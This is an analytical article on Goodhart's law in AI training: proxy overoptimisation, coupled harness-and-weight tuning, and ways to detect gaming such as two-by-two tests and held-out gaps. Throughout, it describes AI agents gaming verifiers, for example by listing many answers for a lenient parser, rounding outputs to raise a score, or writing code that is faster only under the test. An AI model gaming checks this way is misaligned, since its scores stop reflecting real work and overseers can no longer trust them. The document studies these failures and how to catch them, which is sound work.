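|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
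| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base policy has an average true value of 0.3085. Proxy A overrates outputs d and e, which the base policy rarely produces. Proxy B overrates output a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the base policy produces.

Three stand-ins represent the real levers. Flexible training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\lambda \hat R}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, with $\lambda$ rising to 20. Selection is best-of-n with up to 4,096 samples. Bounded prompting can only tilt the probabilities partway along one fixed line, towards either e or a.

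Under proxy A, optimisation helps at first because output c is both good and well scored. Flexible training reaches a true value of about 0.666 and then drops to 0.398. Selection peaks at about 0.680, when n is 8, and then falls towards 0.1 as it concentrates on e. By n = 100 its true value is 0.29, which is below the base, although its score has risen from 0.78 at the peak to 0.95. Bounded prompting ends at 0.603 because its limits keep it from settling on e.

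Under proxy B the limits don't help. All three methods lose true value as they favour a. Bounded prompting, the most restricted lever, ends with a true value of about 0.042 and a score of 0.870. Flexible training, the most flexible lever, still has a true value of about 0.095 at $\lambda=20$, though this ranking depends on where each path stops.

Limiting the distance from the base would also have worked badly here. Best-of-8 under proxy A is about 1.1 nats from the base, while putting all the probability on $a$ under proxy B moves the policy only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. A cap of 0.7 nats would rule out the most useful selection policy under proxy A and allow complete failure under proxy B.

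### Why the best-of-n bound stops at the prompt

For best-of-n, the distance has a simple limit that depends only on the number of samples:

$$d(\text{best-of-}n,\pi_0)\le \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula above can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by score from 0 to 1, assuming no ties. The rank $v$ of an ordinary sample is then equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of $n$ samples has density $nv^{n-1}$. The distance between the two distributions is $\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log(nv^{n-1})\,dv$, which equals the formula. When single outputs have noticeable probability, the true distance is smaller, and Beirami and colleagues prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that the formula is an upper bound. In the five-output example under proxy A, the distance cannot exceed 5.3 nats, because e starts with a probability of 1 in 200.

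The limit is about 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. It grows slowly, but it has no ceiling.

If the developer also changes the prompt, the formula still limits the distance from the newly prompted model that supplies the samples, but not the distance from the system the developer started with. We also can't limit that second distance by adding the distance due to the prompt change to the distance due to selection, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

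The agent with two possible patches shows that adding the distances can greatly underestimate the total change. Suppose a new prompt raises the shortcut's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a distance of 0.37. Best-of-10 then returns the shortcut about 65% of the time. This adds a distance of 0.89 from the prompted model, within the limit of 1.40. The two distances sum to 1.26, but the actual distance from the original agent is 3.85. Best-of-10 with the old prompt would have returned the shortcut 1% of the time, and the new prompt alone would have produced it 10% of the time, so checking each lever separately would miss most of the change.

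### When harder optimisation is useless and when it is harmful

None of this settles whether true value eventually levels off or falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome can depend on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. They write a candidate's score as $S=V+E$, true value plus error, and at first assume that $V$ and $E$ are independent. They then keep only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold $m$, and raise $m$ to represent harder optimisation.

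A very high score can come from high value or from a large error. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the value and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme cases of each become rare.

Suppose true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls exponentially, as $e^{-\lambda x}$. When the threshold is high, a perfect candidate is $e^{\lambda}$ times as likely to pass as a worthless one, and raising the threshold further doesn't change this ratio. The mix of selected candidates therefore stops changing, and their average value levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which more optimisation is useless but does no damage.

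If the errors instead follow a power law, huge errors are much more common. For one such law, with small typical errors and a chance of exceeding $x$ proportional to $x^{-2.5}$, a perfect candidate is 5.7 times as likely as a worthless one to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to pass 10 and 1.03 times as likely to pass 100. As the threshold rises, the average value of the candidates that pass increases at first, then falls back to what it would be with no selection, because selection gradually stops distinguishing good candidates from bad ones. This is the strong form, in which the score and true value become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Selecting past the peak is harmful only compared with stopping there, since average value never falls below its starting point.

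Other combinations of value and error distributions are more favourable. If both are normal, average value keeps rising with the score, though the score predicts differences among the top candidates less well. If value has a heavier tail than error, the candidates with the highest scores nearly always have the highest value too.

The decline can also start at very different points. When true value is bounded and errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a score that has a 0.99 correlation with true value may be unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%. When value also has a power-law tail, they give an example in which harm appears only when selecting around the top one in four million.

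It is a strong assumption that a real evaluator's errors are independent of true value. A test suite, for example, makes its largest errors on patches that imitate its expected outputs, and those patches tend to be worthless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but their tail is heaviest where true value is lowest. Selecting harder on the score then lowers average true value without limit.

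Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that value and error are independent in two settings. With normal distributions, average value still rises without limit, whatever the correlation between value and error, as long as value varies more than error. They call this case benign. If error varies more than value and the two have a strong negative correlation, the result can reverse, but then the score was a bad guide to value from the start.

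In their other setting, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where true value is small. Average value falls towards its minimum of zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an error of a given size is then a stronger sign that the candidate is bad. Tail thickness alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome when value and error depend on each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where value falls towards its minimum, so the independent power-law case above counts as weak in their scheme.

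Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from these results that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue for a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They concede that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Treating the strong regime as a default therefore depends on a judgement about errors nobody has measured. Uncertainty about the tail of the error distribution is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy.

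A pass/fail suite also behaves differently, because no patch can score higher than a pass. Suppose 10% of the agent's attempts at a bug pass, and four in five of those are correct. Best-of-n picks at random among the passing patches, so its chance of returning a correct one rises with n and levels off at 80%. A new prompt or new weights can change the mix of real fixes and shortcuts among the passing patches, but more samples can't.

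### The curves that experiments have measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 generation. They used reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges and supplied the "gold" score. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

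The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $s=\sqrt d$ for the square root of the distance, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=s(\alpha-\beta s),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=s(\alpha-\beta\log s),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the peak is at $s=\alpha/2\beta$, and all the gain is gone at twice that value, or four times the distance in nats. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it at 60,000, and it held up.

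Larger proxy models and more training data both made the decline milder. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for a similar change in score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. Normally distributed noise in the proxy would slow the gains without reversing them. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

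In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four reinforcement-learning environments with flawed rewards. They varied the agents' capabilities by changing model size, training length, observation noise and the resolution of the action space, which is how finely an agent can control its actions. More capable agents often got higher proxy reward and lower true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a threshold and true reward dropped sharply. Finer control increases an agent's reach, so this is early experimental evidence that greater reach can make gaming worse.

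Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, with the peak at nearly the same distance. They tried only two sizes, and a larger model answering the same prompts doesn't gain new kinds of action. They also cautioned that their curves might not hold for systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which their models could not do.

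Later work made the rise and fall look less universal. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran tens of thousands of tests in small artificial environments and found that true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of them. The figure depends on how they generated the environments and the flawed rewards, but it shows that decline is common but not inevitable. They explain the drop geometrically. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and optimisation moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may at first raise true reward too. When the path hits a face of the solid, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower true reward while still raising the proxy.

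*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows the same curve in methods that train a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth optimising, given the amount of data behind the proxy. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With $N$ comparisons and a distance limit of $d$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

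$$\sqrt{\min\{\log N,\,d\}}.$$

Once the distance $d$ exceeds about $\log N$, increasing it further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log N}$ by about 40%.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log N}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and $\log N$ explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The gold standard was again a model, and both optimisation methods only selected or reweighted answers that an unchanged model had already produced. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and weight training to future work.

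## Tuning two levers in turn against the same score

A new prompt and a larger number of samples can each look fairly safe alone but lead to the shortcut most of the time when a developer uses both. The same could happen in a loop that alternates between tuning an agent's harness and its weights, because the loop tests each change only with the current version of the other. SIA, the self-improving system that Hexo Labs released in May 2026, is such a loop, and its paper includes a hypothesis about how it could go wrong.

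### How SIA works

A developer gives SIA a description of a task and a verifier that scores attempts. The system then goes through these steps:

1. A language model, which Hebbar and colleagues call the Meta-Agent, writes the first harness.
2. The task agent, which consists of this harness and the model gpt-oss-120b, attempts the task, and the verifier scores it.
3. Another language model, the Feedback-Agent, reads the harness code, the scores and the full log of the run, including every prompt, response and tool call.
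4. The Feedback-Agent chooses either to rewrite part of the harness or to train the weights by reward. If it chooses training, it also picks the training algorithm.
5. The changed agent runs again, and the loop continues until its budget of steps runs out.

The verifier stays the same throughout. Hebbar and colleagues tested SIA on three tasks. In LawBench, the agent reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case and picks the charge from 191 possibilities. In TriMul, it writes a fast GPU program for an operation used in predicting protein structures, and the reward is 1,500 divided by the runtime in microseconds. In the denoising task, it reconstructs gene activity in single cells from incomplete measurements.

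| Task | Initial score | Harness only | Harness and weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LawBench (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| TriMul (reward) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Denoising (normalised score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The combined system also beats the previous best results that Hebbar and colleagues cite, which were 45.0%, 1.292 and 0.240. SIA can alternate freely between the levers, but on all three tasks the Feedback-Agent edited the harness until the score stalled and then switched to the weights.

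Weight training clearly raised the score above the level where harness edits had stalled. We can't tell how much the harness edits contributed to the final result, because Hebbar and colleagues don't report a run that combines weight training with the initial harness. On TriMul, harness edits cut the runtime by only about an eighth, and training then cut it by more than nine-tenths, so training might have done nearly as well without them. Every score also comes from the verifier that guided the tuning, so none is an independent estimate of true value.

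### The LawBench test split

LawBench has 5,332 training cases and 913 test cases. Hebbar and colleagues state that all their evaluations use the held-out test split, but they also write that each attempt during weight training was a classification script "executed against the test split". Read literally, this means the training algorithm adjusted the weights to raise accuracy on the same 913 cases that produced the 70.1%. The split would then not be held out, because the optimiser never gets the items or results of a held-out test. The harness edits may have the same problem, because the Feedback-Agent reads a log of every case in the evaluation dataset.

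The wording may be loose. If it is accurate, 70.1% is a score on cases the system was tuned on, and accuracy on new cases could be lower. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point gain, since the sampling error on 913 cases is only about 1.5 points. But training can also favour scripts that suit those cases for reasons that don't apply to others. Hebbar and colleagues could settle this by freezing the final agent and running it on cases that weren't used to tune either lever.

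Other work on self-improving agents reports results in a similar way. *SBCO* (Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives its main results on a full set of tasks that includes the ones used for tuning. It notes that the Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines, two systems in which a coding agent rewrites its own code, also select and report on the same benchmark. It argues that this is fair because tuning produces general programs rather than stored answers, and supports this by reporting training and validation results separately. That support is needed because a program can consist of stored answers, as the lookup-table "compiler" in *SpecBench* did.

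### The rounding step in the denoising task

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell, but it misses many of them, which leaves false zeros in the data. An established method called MAGIC fills the gaps by averaging over similar cells. In SIA's denoising task, the agent adjusts MAGIC's settings and processing steps, and the verifier compares the output with a reference for cells from the pancreas. With harness edits alone, the score stalled at 0.241. After the first round of weight training, the model added two final steps that set negative values to zero and rounded everything to whole numbers, and the score rose to 0.289.

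Hebbar and colleagues call this a trivially correct biological constraint. Molecule counts are whole numbers, but a denoised value is often an estimate of how active a gene is, and the best estimate of a count can be fractional. If a gene averages 0.4 molecules in one type of cell and 0.1 in another, rounding both values to 0 erases the difference.

Judging by its name, mse_norm probably measures squared error. If so, the best estimate of an uncertain count is its average, and rounding that average can only increase the expected error. Rounding can help when the estimates are wrong, for example when MAGIC has spread small positive values to nearly inactive genes. If a gene's true average is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.3, rounding the estimate to 0 reduces its squared distance to the true average from 0.0625 to 0.0025. The higher score could therefore reflect a real correction or a verifier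 that gives too much credit for zeros.

A simple first check would be to add only the two operations to the best harness-only result, which would show how much of the gain they explain. Researchers could then compare the rounded and unrounded data on questions biologists care about: whether cells still separate into known types, whether genes that work together still vary together, and whether the estimates agree with an independent measurement of the same tissue, such as molecule counts from microscopy. Genes with low activity deserve the closest attention because rounding changes them most, and the comparison should include tissues other than the pancreas. If rounding makes these results worse while the score rises, it is proxy gaming.

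The rounding step also weakens the paper's broader claim that weight training supplies knowledge that no harness edit can. The step is two lines of code that would fit easily in the harness, but the search didn't find them.

### The coupled-gaming hypothesis

Hebbar and colleagues list a problem they call "coupled co-evolutionary Goodhart" among SIA's limitations. The harness search settles on harnesses that the current weights can easily exploit, and training then fits the weights to data from a harness that will later change. They expect the process to end at a Nash equilibrium between two optimisers, neither of which has access to the other's update history. There, they suggest, the score can look strong but collapse if either component changes. They don't test this hypothesis experimentally. They don't swap components, perturb the final system or score it with a second verifier.

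A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Game theorists mostly use the idea for players who want different things, but here both levers have the same payoff, the score. If $S(h,w)$ is the score of harness $h$ with weights $w$, the pair $(h^*,w^*)$ is an equilibrium when

$$S(h^*,w^*)\ge S(h,w^*)\ \text{for all } h,\qquad S(h^*,w^*)\ge S(h^*,w)\ \text{for all } w.$$

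This means that changing either lever alone can't raise the score. The highest-scoring pair always meets both conditions, but other pairs may meet them too. Suppose a new tool helps only after training has taught the model to use it, and the training helps only if the tool is there. An agent with neither is then at an equilibrium, even though making both changes would improve it. Tuning one lever at a time misses this improvement, but that isn't gaming the score.

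An equilibrium isn't necessarily fragile either. Any move away from a strict maximum lowers the score, but the drop could be a tenth of a point or fifty points. The conditions also give no information about true value, because they involve only the score.

SIA may not reach an equilibrium anyway, because it stops when its budget runs out and each search tries only some of the possible changes. The denoising harness stalled at 0.241 when a two-line edit could probably have raised its score, so the search doesn't seem to have reached a maximum even for the harness alone.

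### A parser and a set of weights

Tuning two levers in turn can still lead to gaming that neither lever would reach alone. Suppose an agent answers questions and a grader gives credit whenever the text it receives contains the right answer. One lever is the parser, the harness code that passes the agent's output to the grader. A strict parser passes on only the last line, and a lenient one passes on the whole response. The other lever is the agent's weights. With honest weights, the agent gives one answer, and with exploiting weights, it lists many possible answers.

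| Parser | Weights | Score | True value | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | Honest | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Lenient | Honest | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Strict | Exploiting | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Lenient | Exploiting | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The agent starts with the strict parser and honest weights, and tuning either lever alone from there doesn't lead to serious gaming. If the developer tunes only the harness, the lenient parser scores one point higher, so the developer adopts it and tuning ends. The extra point is undeserved because it comes from responses that mention the right answer before settling on a wrong one, but true value stays at 0.70. If the developer tunes only the weights, listing answers lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.66, so training keeps the honest weights.

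Tuning the harness and the weights in turn leads to the exploit. The harness search adopts the lenient parser because it raises the score by one point. With that parser in place, listing answers raises the score from 0.71 to 0.95, so training moves to the exploiting weights and true value falls to 0.20. Going back to the strict parser would now lower the score by 29 points. The order of tuning also matters. A loop that trains the weights first and then edits the harness would stop at the lenient parser with honest weights, unless it then trained the weights again.

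The lenient parser with exploiting weights is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, and it also has the highest score. An optimiser that controlled both levers at once would therefore have chosen the same pair, and sooner. The grader's error existed before any tuning began, but coupling the levers made it possible to reach the error through a change that looked harmless.

If the lenient parser scored 0.69 with honest weights, a loop that accepts only improvements would keep the strict parser, and tuning one lever at a time would be safer than tuning both at once. But on 200 questions, the standard error of a score near 0.70 is about three points, so the loop could easily accept the lenient parser by luck.

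Designers of real evaluators have had to guard against the same trick. In *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges answers to search questions, with instructions to reject any response that lists several candidates, even if one is right. The verifier also extracts the final answer itself, and the harness search cannot change that step. In SIA, by contrast, answer extraction is part of the harness.

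### How blind the two updates are

Hebbar and colleagues' description of two blind optimisers doesn't fit their own system very well. A single Feedback-Agent chooses both harness edits and weight updates, and elsewhere in the paper they explain that both are based on runs of the current weights in the current harness. Harness edits respond to logs of such runs, and weight training learns from the attempts.

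The updates may still not take earlier versions into account. In the paper's formula for a harness edit, the Feedback-Agent receives only the task description and the latest harness, log and scores. WHALE's harness search keeps every harness it has tried and the logs of its runs, but it starts a new archive after each round of weight training.

A fuller history wouldn't have prevented gaming in the parser example. The harness search tested the lenient parser with the honest weights, and the problem arose in the training that followed. Even a search that could predict the effect of that training would have chosen the lenient parser, because it leads to a score of 0.95. Better information about the other lever makes the loop more effective at raising the score, whether or not true value also rises.

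### The two-by-two test

A developer can test for this kind of gaming by saving the harness and weights from before and after tuning and running all four combinations on the same tasks. Let $S_{10}$ be the score of the new harness with the old weights, and so on. The interaction is

$$I=S_{11}-S_{10}-S_{01}+S_{00},$$

which is zero when the effects of the two changes simply add up. In the parser example, the interaction in the score is $0.95-0.71-0.66+0.70=0.28$. In true value it is $0.20-0.70-0.64+0.70=-0.44$, and in the proxy gap it is therefore 0.72.

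A positive interaction in the score isn't enough to identify gaming, because a useful tool and a model that has learned to use it also produce one. The levers normally depend on each other. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes another system that alternates between harness and weights, and notes that changing the weights alters which harness edits are meaningful. *JoMoHa* (2026) warns that simple alternation doesn't ensure that the two stay compatible. The test therefore also needs a more accurate measure of success. Gaming is likely if the interaction is positive in the score but negative in the more accurate measure. Testing on new tasks with the same grader isn't enough, because weights that exploit the grader would probably still score about 0.95.

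The test needs a fair number of tasks because the errors of four estimates add up. With 200 different questions for each combination in the parser example, the standard error of the score's interaction would be about 6 points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 28 points but not one of 5. Running all four combinations on the same questions usually reduces the error.

Swapping components shows whether the final harness and weights depend on each other, but not what would have happened if the developer had tuned only one lever, because the developer trained the new weights under the new harness. Finding that out requires separate runs that start from the same agent and tune only the harness or only the weights.

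Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, alternated between tuning the harness and the weights of a customer-service agent that must follow a written policy on retail orders or airline bookings. The agent uses Gemma 4, a model with 12 billion parameters. In each of two rounds, the original model studied failed conversations and wrote new rules into the harness, and then the researchers trained the agent's weights with reinforcement learning. They tuned and selected versions on tasks that a program had generated from the policy, and reserved the benchmark's official tasks, 114 for retail and 50 for airlines, for the final results. However, they designed the generated tasks to match the official mix of topics.

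| Harness rules | Weights | Retail success | Airline success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Old | Old | 72.6% | 56.0% |
| New | Old | 77.4% | 68.5% |
| Old | New | 78.3% | 62.5% |
| New | New | 85.1% | 75.5% |

The interactions were 2.0 points for retail and 0.5 for airlines, so the two levers contributed almost independently. Both mixed versions also beat the original agent, which is evidence against the idea that changing either component would break the system. On a stricter measure, the probability that four attempts at a task all succeed, the retail interaction was 12.3 points. Its 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 25.4, so it may be due to chance.

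This experiment tested for dependence on the tuning tasks more thoroughly than for gaming. The official score depends on the final database and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a rule telling the agent to skip a required confirmation could raise this score while violating the policy. To reduce the risk, they had the model look for cases where each new rule would break the policy, and this review blocked 30 edits. But they didn't measure policy violations separately in the four combinations. Their comparison of related systems lists SIA as having no results on tasks kept out of both tuning and selection.

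### WHALE

Kim and colleagues alternate between short phases of tuning the model's weights and tuning its harness. In the weight phase, the model attempts each problem eight times and learns to imitate the attempts the verifier accepts. In the harness phase, Claude Opus 4.7 proposes three new harnesses at a time, and the system scores each on 256 training problems and keeps the best harness so far. In the main experiments, each cycle covers 60% of the weight-training data and then runs six rounds of harness proposals.

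The experiments tested small Qwen models on search questions, mathematics and chess puzzles. Each single-lever run tuned its lever as much as the alternating run tuned that lever. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

| Tuning | Search | Mathematics | Chess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harness only | 38.29% | 0.42% | 19.82% |
| Weights only | 38.27% | 15.42% | 22.17% |
| Alternating | 48.34% | 24.79% | 29.83% |

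The test problems are separate from the training problems, and five of the seven search datasets in the test contributed nothing to training. The gains therefore carry over to some unseen tasks. But the algorithm returns the pair of harness and weights that did best on the test set, and Kim and colleagues report each run's best test accuracy. This makes the figures somewhat optimistic, especially in mathematics, where the test has only 60 problems. The same verifier accepts training attempts, selects harnesses and scores the test, so a consistent error in it would also raise the test results.

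A comparison of schedules is more relevant to coupled gaming. When Kim and colleagues ran one long weight phase followed by one long harness phase, accuracy reached only 43.02% on search and 15.63% on mathematics. They attribute this to tuning each lever too closely to the current state of the other, which later changes. That may explain the weight phase, but the harness phase came last, so the weights it was tuned to never changed. In mathematics, the harness search kept improving its score on the 256 training problems, but test accuracy ended just 0.21 points above the weights-only result, or one more correct attempt out of 480. Overfitting to the training problems is enough to explain why the test gain was so small.

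One run with very short phases came closer to the mechanism in the parser example. After only two rounds of proposals, the search accepted a harness that had scored well by chance. The model then adapted to this harness, and training became so unstable that the researchers stopped it. The model's training built on an error from the harness search, though that error came from chance rather than a flaw in the verifier.

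The levers also helped each other in useful ways. In mathematics, harness search alone raised the share of responses with a readable final answer from 0.00% to 0.63%, using 46,080 attempts. After a short phase of weight training, the search raised it from 0.83% to 4.38% with a tenth as many attempts. Kim and colleagues compare whole runs without swapping harnesses and weights between them, so WHALE provides no two-by-two test of the final components.

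### Both schedules on separate test tasks

In *VACE*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) compared the SIA and WHALE schedules using separate tasks for training, validation and testing. They rebuilt both with their own optimisers, so the results are about the order of updates, not the original systems. Their own method, VACE, alternates like WHALE but adds a gate. After each phase of weight training, it accepts a new harness only if that harness beats the old one on the validation tasks with the updated weights. The table gives test scores on questions about documents (OfficeQA) and on office workflows (AutomationBench).

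| Method | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| No tuning | 32.11% | 50.26% |
| Harness only | 35.28% | 61.62% |
| Weights only | 38.83% | 66.10% |
| Harness, then weights (SIA schedule) | 40.67% | 65.35% |
| Alternating (WHALE schedule) | 40.67% | 68.25% |
| Alternating with a gate (VACE) | 45.26% | 75.19% |

On AutomationBench, the SIA schedule did slightly worse than weight training alone. Because Qi and colleagues also tuned each lever separately, we can calculate the interaction between the two kinds of tuning under the SIA schedule. It is −1.3 points on OfficeQA and −12.1 on AutomationBench, meaning the levers' gains overlapped. Each figure comes from repeated tests of a single trained agent, so another training run might give a different result.

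Of the 44 harness edits VACE proposed, 17 lowered the validation score and two left it unchanged. An ungated loop would have trained the weights on top of harmful edits like these. The gate wouldn't stop the loop in the parser example, though, because the lenient parser scores higher on any tasks the same grader marks.

The selected OfficeQA agent scored 60.37% on validation but 45.26% on the test, while the untuned agent scored about 30% on validation and 32% on the test. With only 53 validation questions, some of the gap between the selected agent's two scores is probably due to luck in choosing the best version. Qi and colleagues suggest running saved weights with different saved harnesses to see how well they fit together, but haven't done so.

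### HELIX

*HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) proposes a longer cycle in which the developer builds many harnesses for the current model, trains the model on the resulting runs, and then rebuilds the harnesses for the updated model. Fan and Huang carried out the first stage and prepared data for the second, but didn't train an updated model, so *HELIX* can't show how harness and weight changes affect each other over several rounds.

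Instead, they divided four open-source harnesses into interchangeable parts and made 64 recombinations based on one of them, Pi. All the harnesses ran the same model once on each of 100 programming tasks. Pi solved 50 tasks, the best recombination solved 52, and 23 recombinations solved none. A two-task lead is easy to get by luck when choosing the best of 64. The main comparison also used only each task's public tests, so it doesn't show how the solutions would do on hidden ones. On 55 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Pi and the two leading recombinations each solved 44, while two other recombinations solved 46.

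The complete failures suggest that parts of a harness can depend on each other as strongly as a harness and weights can. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of a new output filter that removes the error message a new check needs to read. It also cites a controlled comparison in which editing every part of a harness at once gave worse results on held-out tasks than leaving the harness unchanged.

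The training data that Fan and Huang prepared could carry an evaluator's errors from the harness into the weights. If a harness helps wrong patches pass, a model trained on every passing run will produce more wrong patches. The official evaluator accepted 411 SWE-bench runs, of which 48 had patches that changed test files. Such changes can be legitimate but need checking. Only 205 runs changed production code alone and left no stray files. Fan and Huang therefore label these runs by patch quality as well as by whether the patch passed, and use some as examples to avoid. They don't yet have an updated model, so they can't tell whether this filtering keeps the evaluator's errors out of the weights.

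## Measuring gaming with tests the optimiser never sees

The two-by-two test reveals gaming only if the developer has a more accurate measure of success than the score. Developers often use a second set of tests that had no influence on the tuning. If the score rises much more than the results on those tests, part of the gain did not carry over to them.

### The held-out gap

Write $S_0$ and $S_1$ for the optimised score before and after tuning, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ for the results of an independent measure at the same two points. The held-out gap is

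$$H=(S_1-S_0)-(T_1-T_0).$$

Suppose the repair agent's pass rate rises from 50% to 70% on the bugs used for tuning. On new bugs, the share of patches that expert reviewers judge correct rises from 45% to 53%. The held-out gap is $20-8=12$ percentage points. If the reviewers are too strict by the same amount both times, the error cancels out.

A positive gap doesn't establish gaming, but another measurement can help narrow down the cause. Suppose the developer also runs ordinary test suites on the new bugs, and the pass rate rises from 50% to 64%. Six of the 12 points in the gap are then gains that didn't carry over to the new bugs. The other six are gains in passing tests without a matching improvement in the reviewers' verdicts.

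The gains that did not carry over to the new bugs may have been luck, in which case they would mostly vanish if the developer reran the same agent on the old bugs. If they survive the rerun, the agent may have overfitted, meaning that it learned habits that happen to suit those bugs, or it may have gamed the test by memorising answers, like the lookup table presented as a compiler in *SpecBench*. Overfitting and memorisation can produce the same numbers, so somebody has to read the code to tell them apart.

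The disagreement between the suites and the reviewers also has several possible explanations. The suites may be passing bad patches, the reviewers may be rejecting good ones, or the reviewers may be asking for more than the suites test.

A harder second test can produce a gap in pass rates without any gaming. Suppose each feature of a program works with probability $p$, independently of the others. A test of one feature passes with probability $p$, and a test that passes only if three features all work does so with probability $p^3$. At $p=0.9$ the pass rates are 90% and 73%, a gap of 17 points. A test that needs ten working features passes only 35% of the time.

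Comparing gains instead of levels doesn't solve this. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the single-feature pass rate gains 40 points and the three-feature pass rate gains 60, so the held-out gap is −20 points, low enough for a developer to hide a fair amount of gaming.

A gap near zero is reassuring only if the independent measure can detect the errors the optimiser might exploit, and new tests marked by the same grader usually can't detect them.

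One design has two evaluators mark the same work, which rules out differences in difficulty. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains the weights of small language models on programming tasks, with most of the reward coming from a leaky evaluator. A strict evaluator, which has no influence on the training, marks the same submissions on the same test cases, so any difference between the two pass rates must come from the evaluators.

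### Code that is faster only in the test

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao et al., ICLR 2026), which preceded *SpecBench*, used two benchmarks to study agents that try to make programs run better. On KernelBench, agents speed up GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The agent sees how fast its kernel runs in isolation, while the hidden evaluation measures the speed of a complete model-training job that uses the kernel. On ALE-Bench, agents write programs for problems such as scheduling and packing. They see scores on a limited set of cases, and the hidden evaluation uses the full set.

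The researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on 43 kernel tasks and ten ALE-Bench problems, with 100 optimisation steps per run and three runs of each combination. They counted a run as reward hacking if the visible result improved and the hidden one did not. By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench optimisations were reward hacking.

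The five agent configurations differed only in whether and when the model reviewed its own work. In a review, the model read the history of its edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, later prompts included the warning. The table gives hacking rates averaged over the three models.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
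| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After a marked rise in the score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

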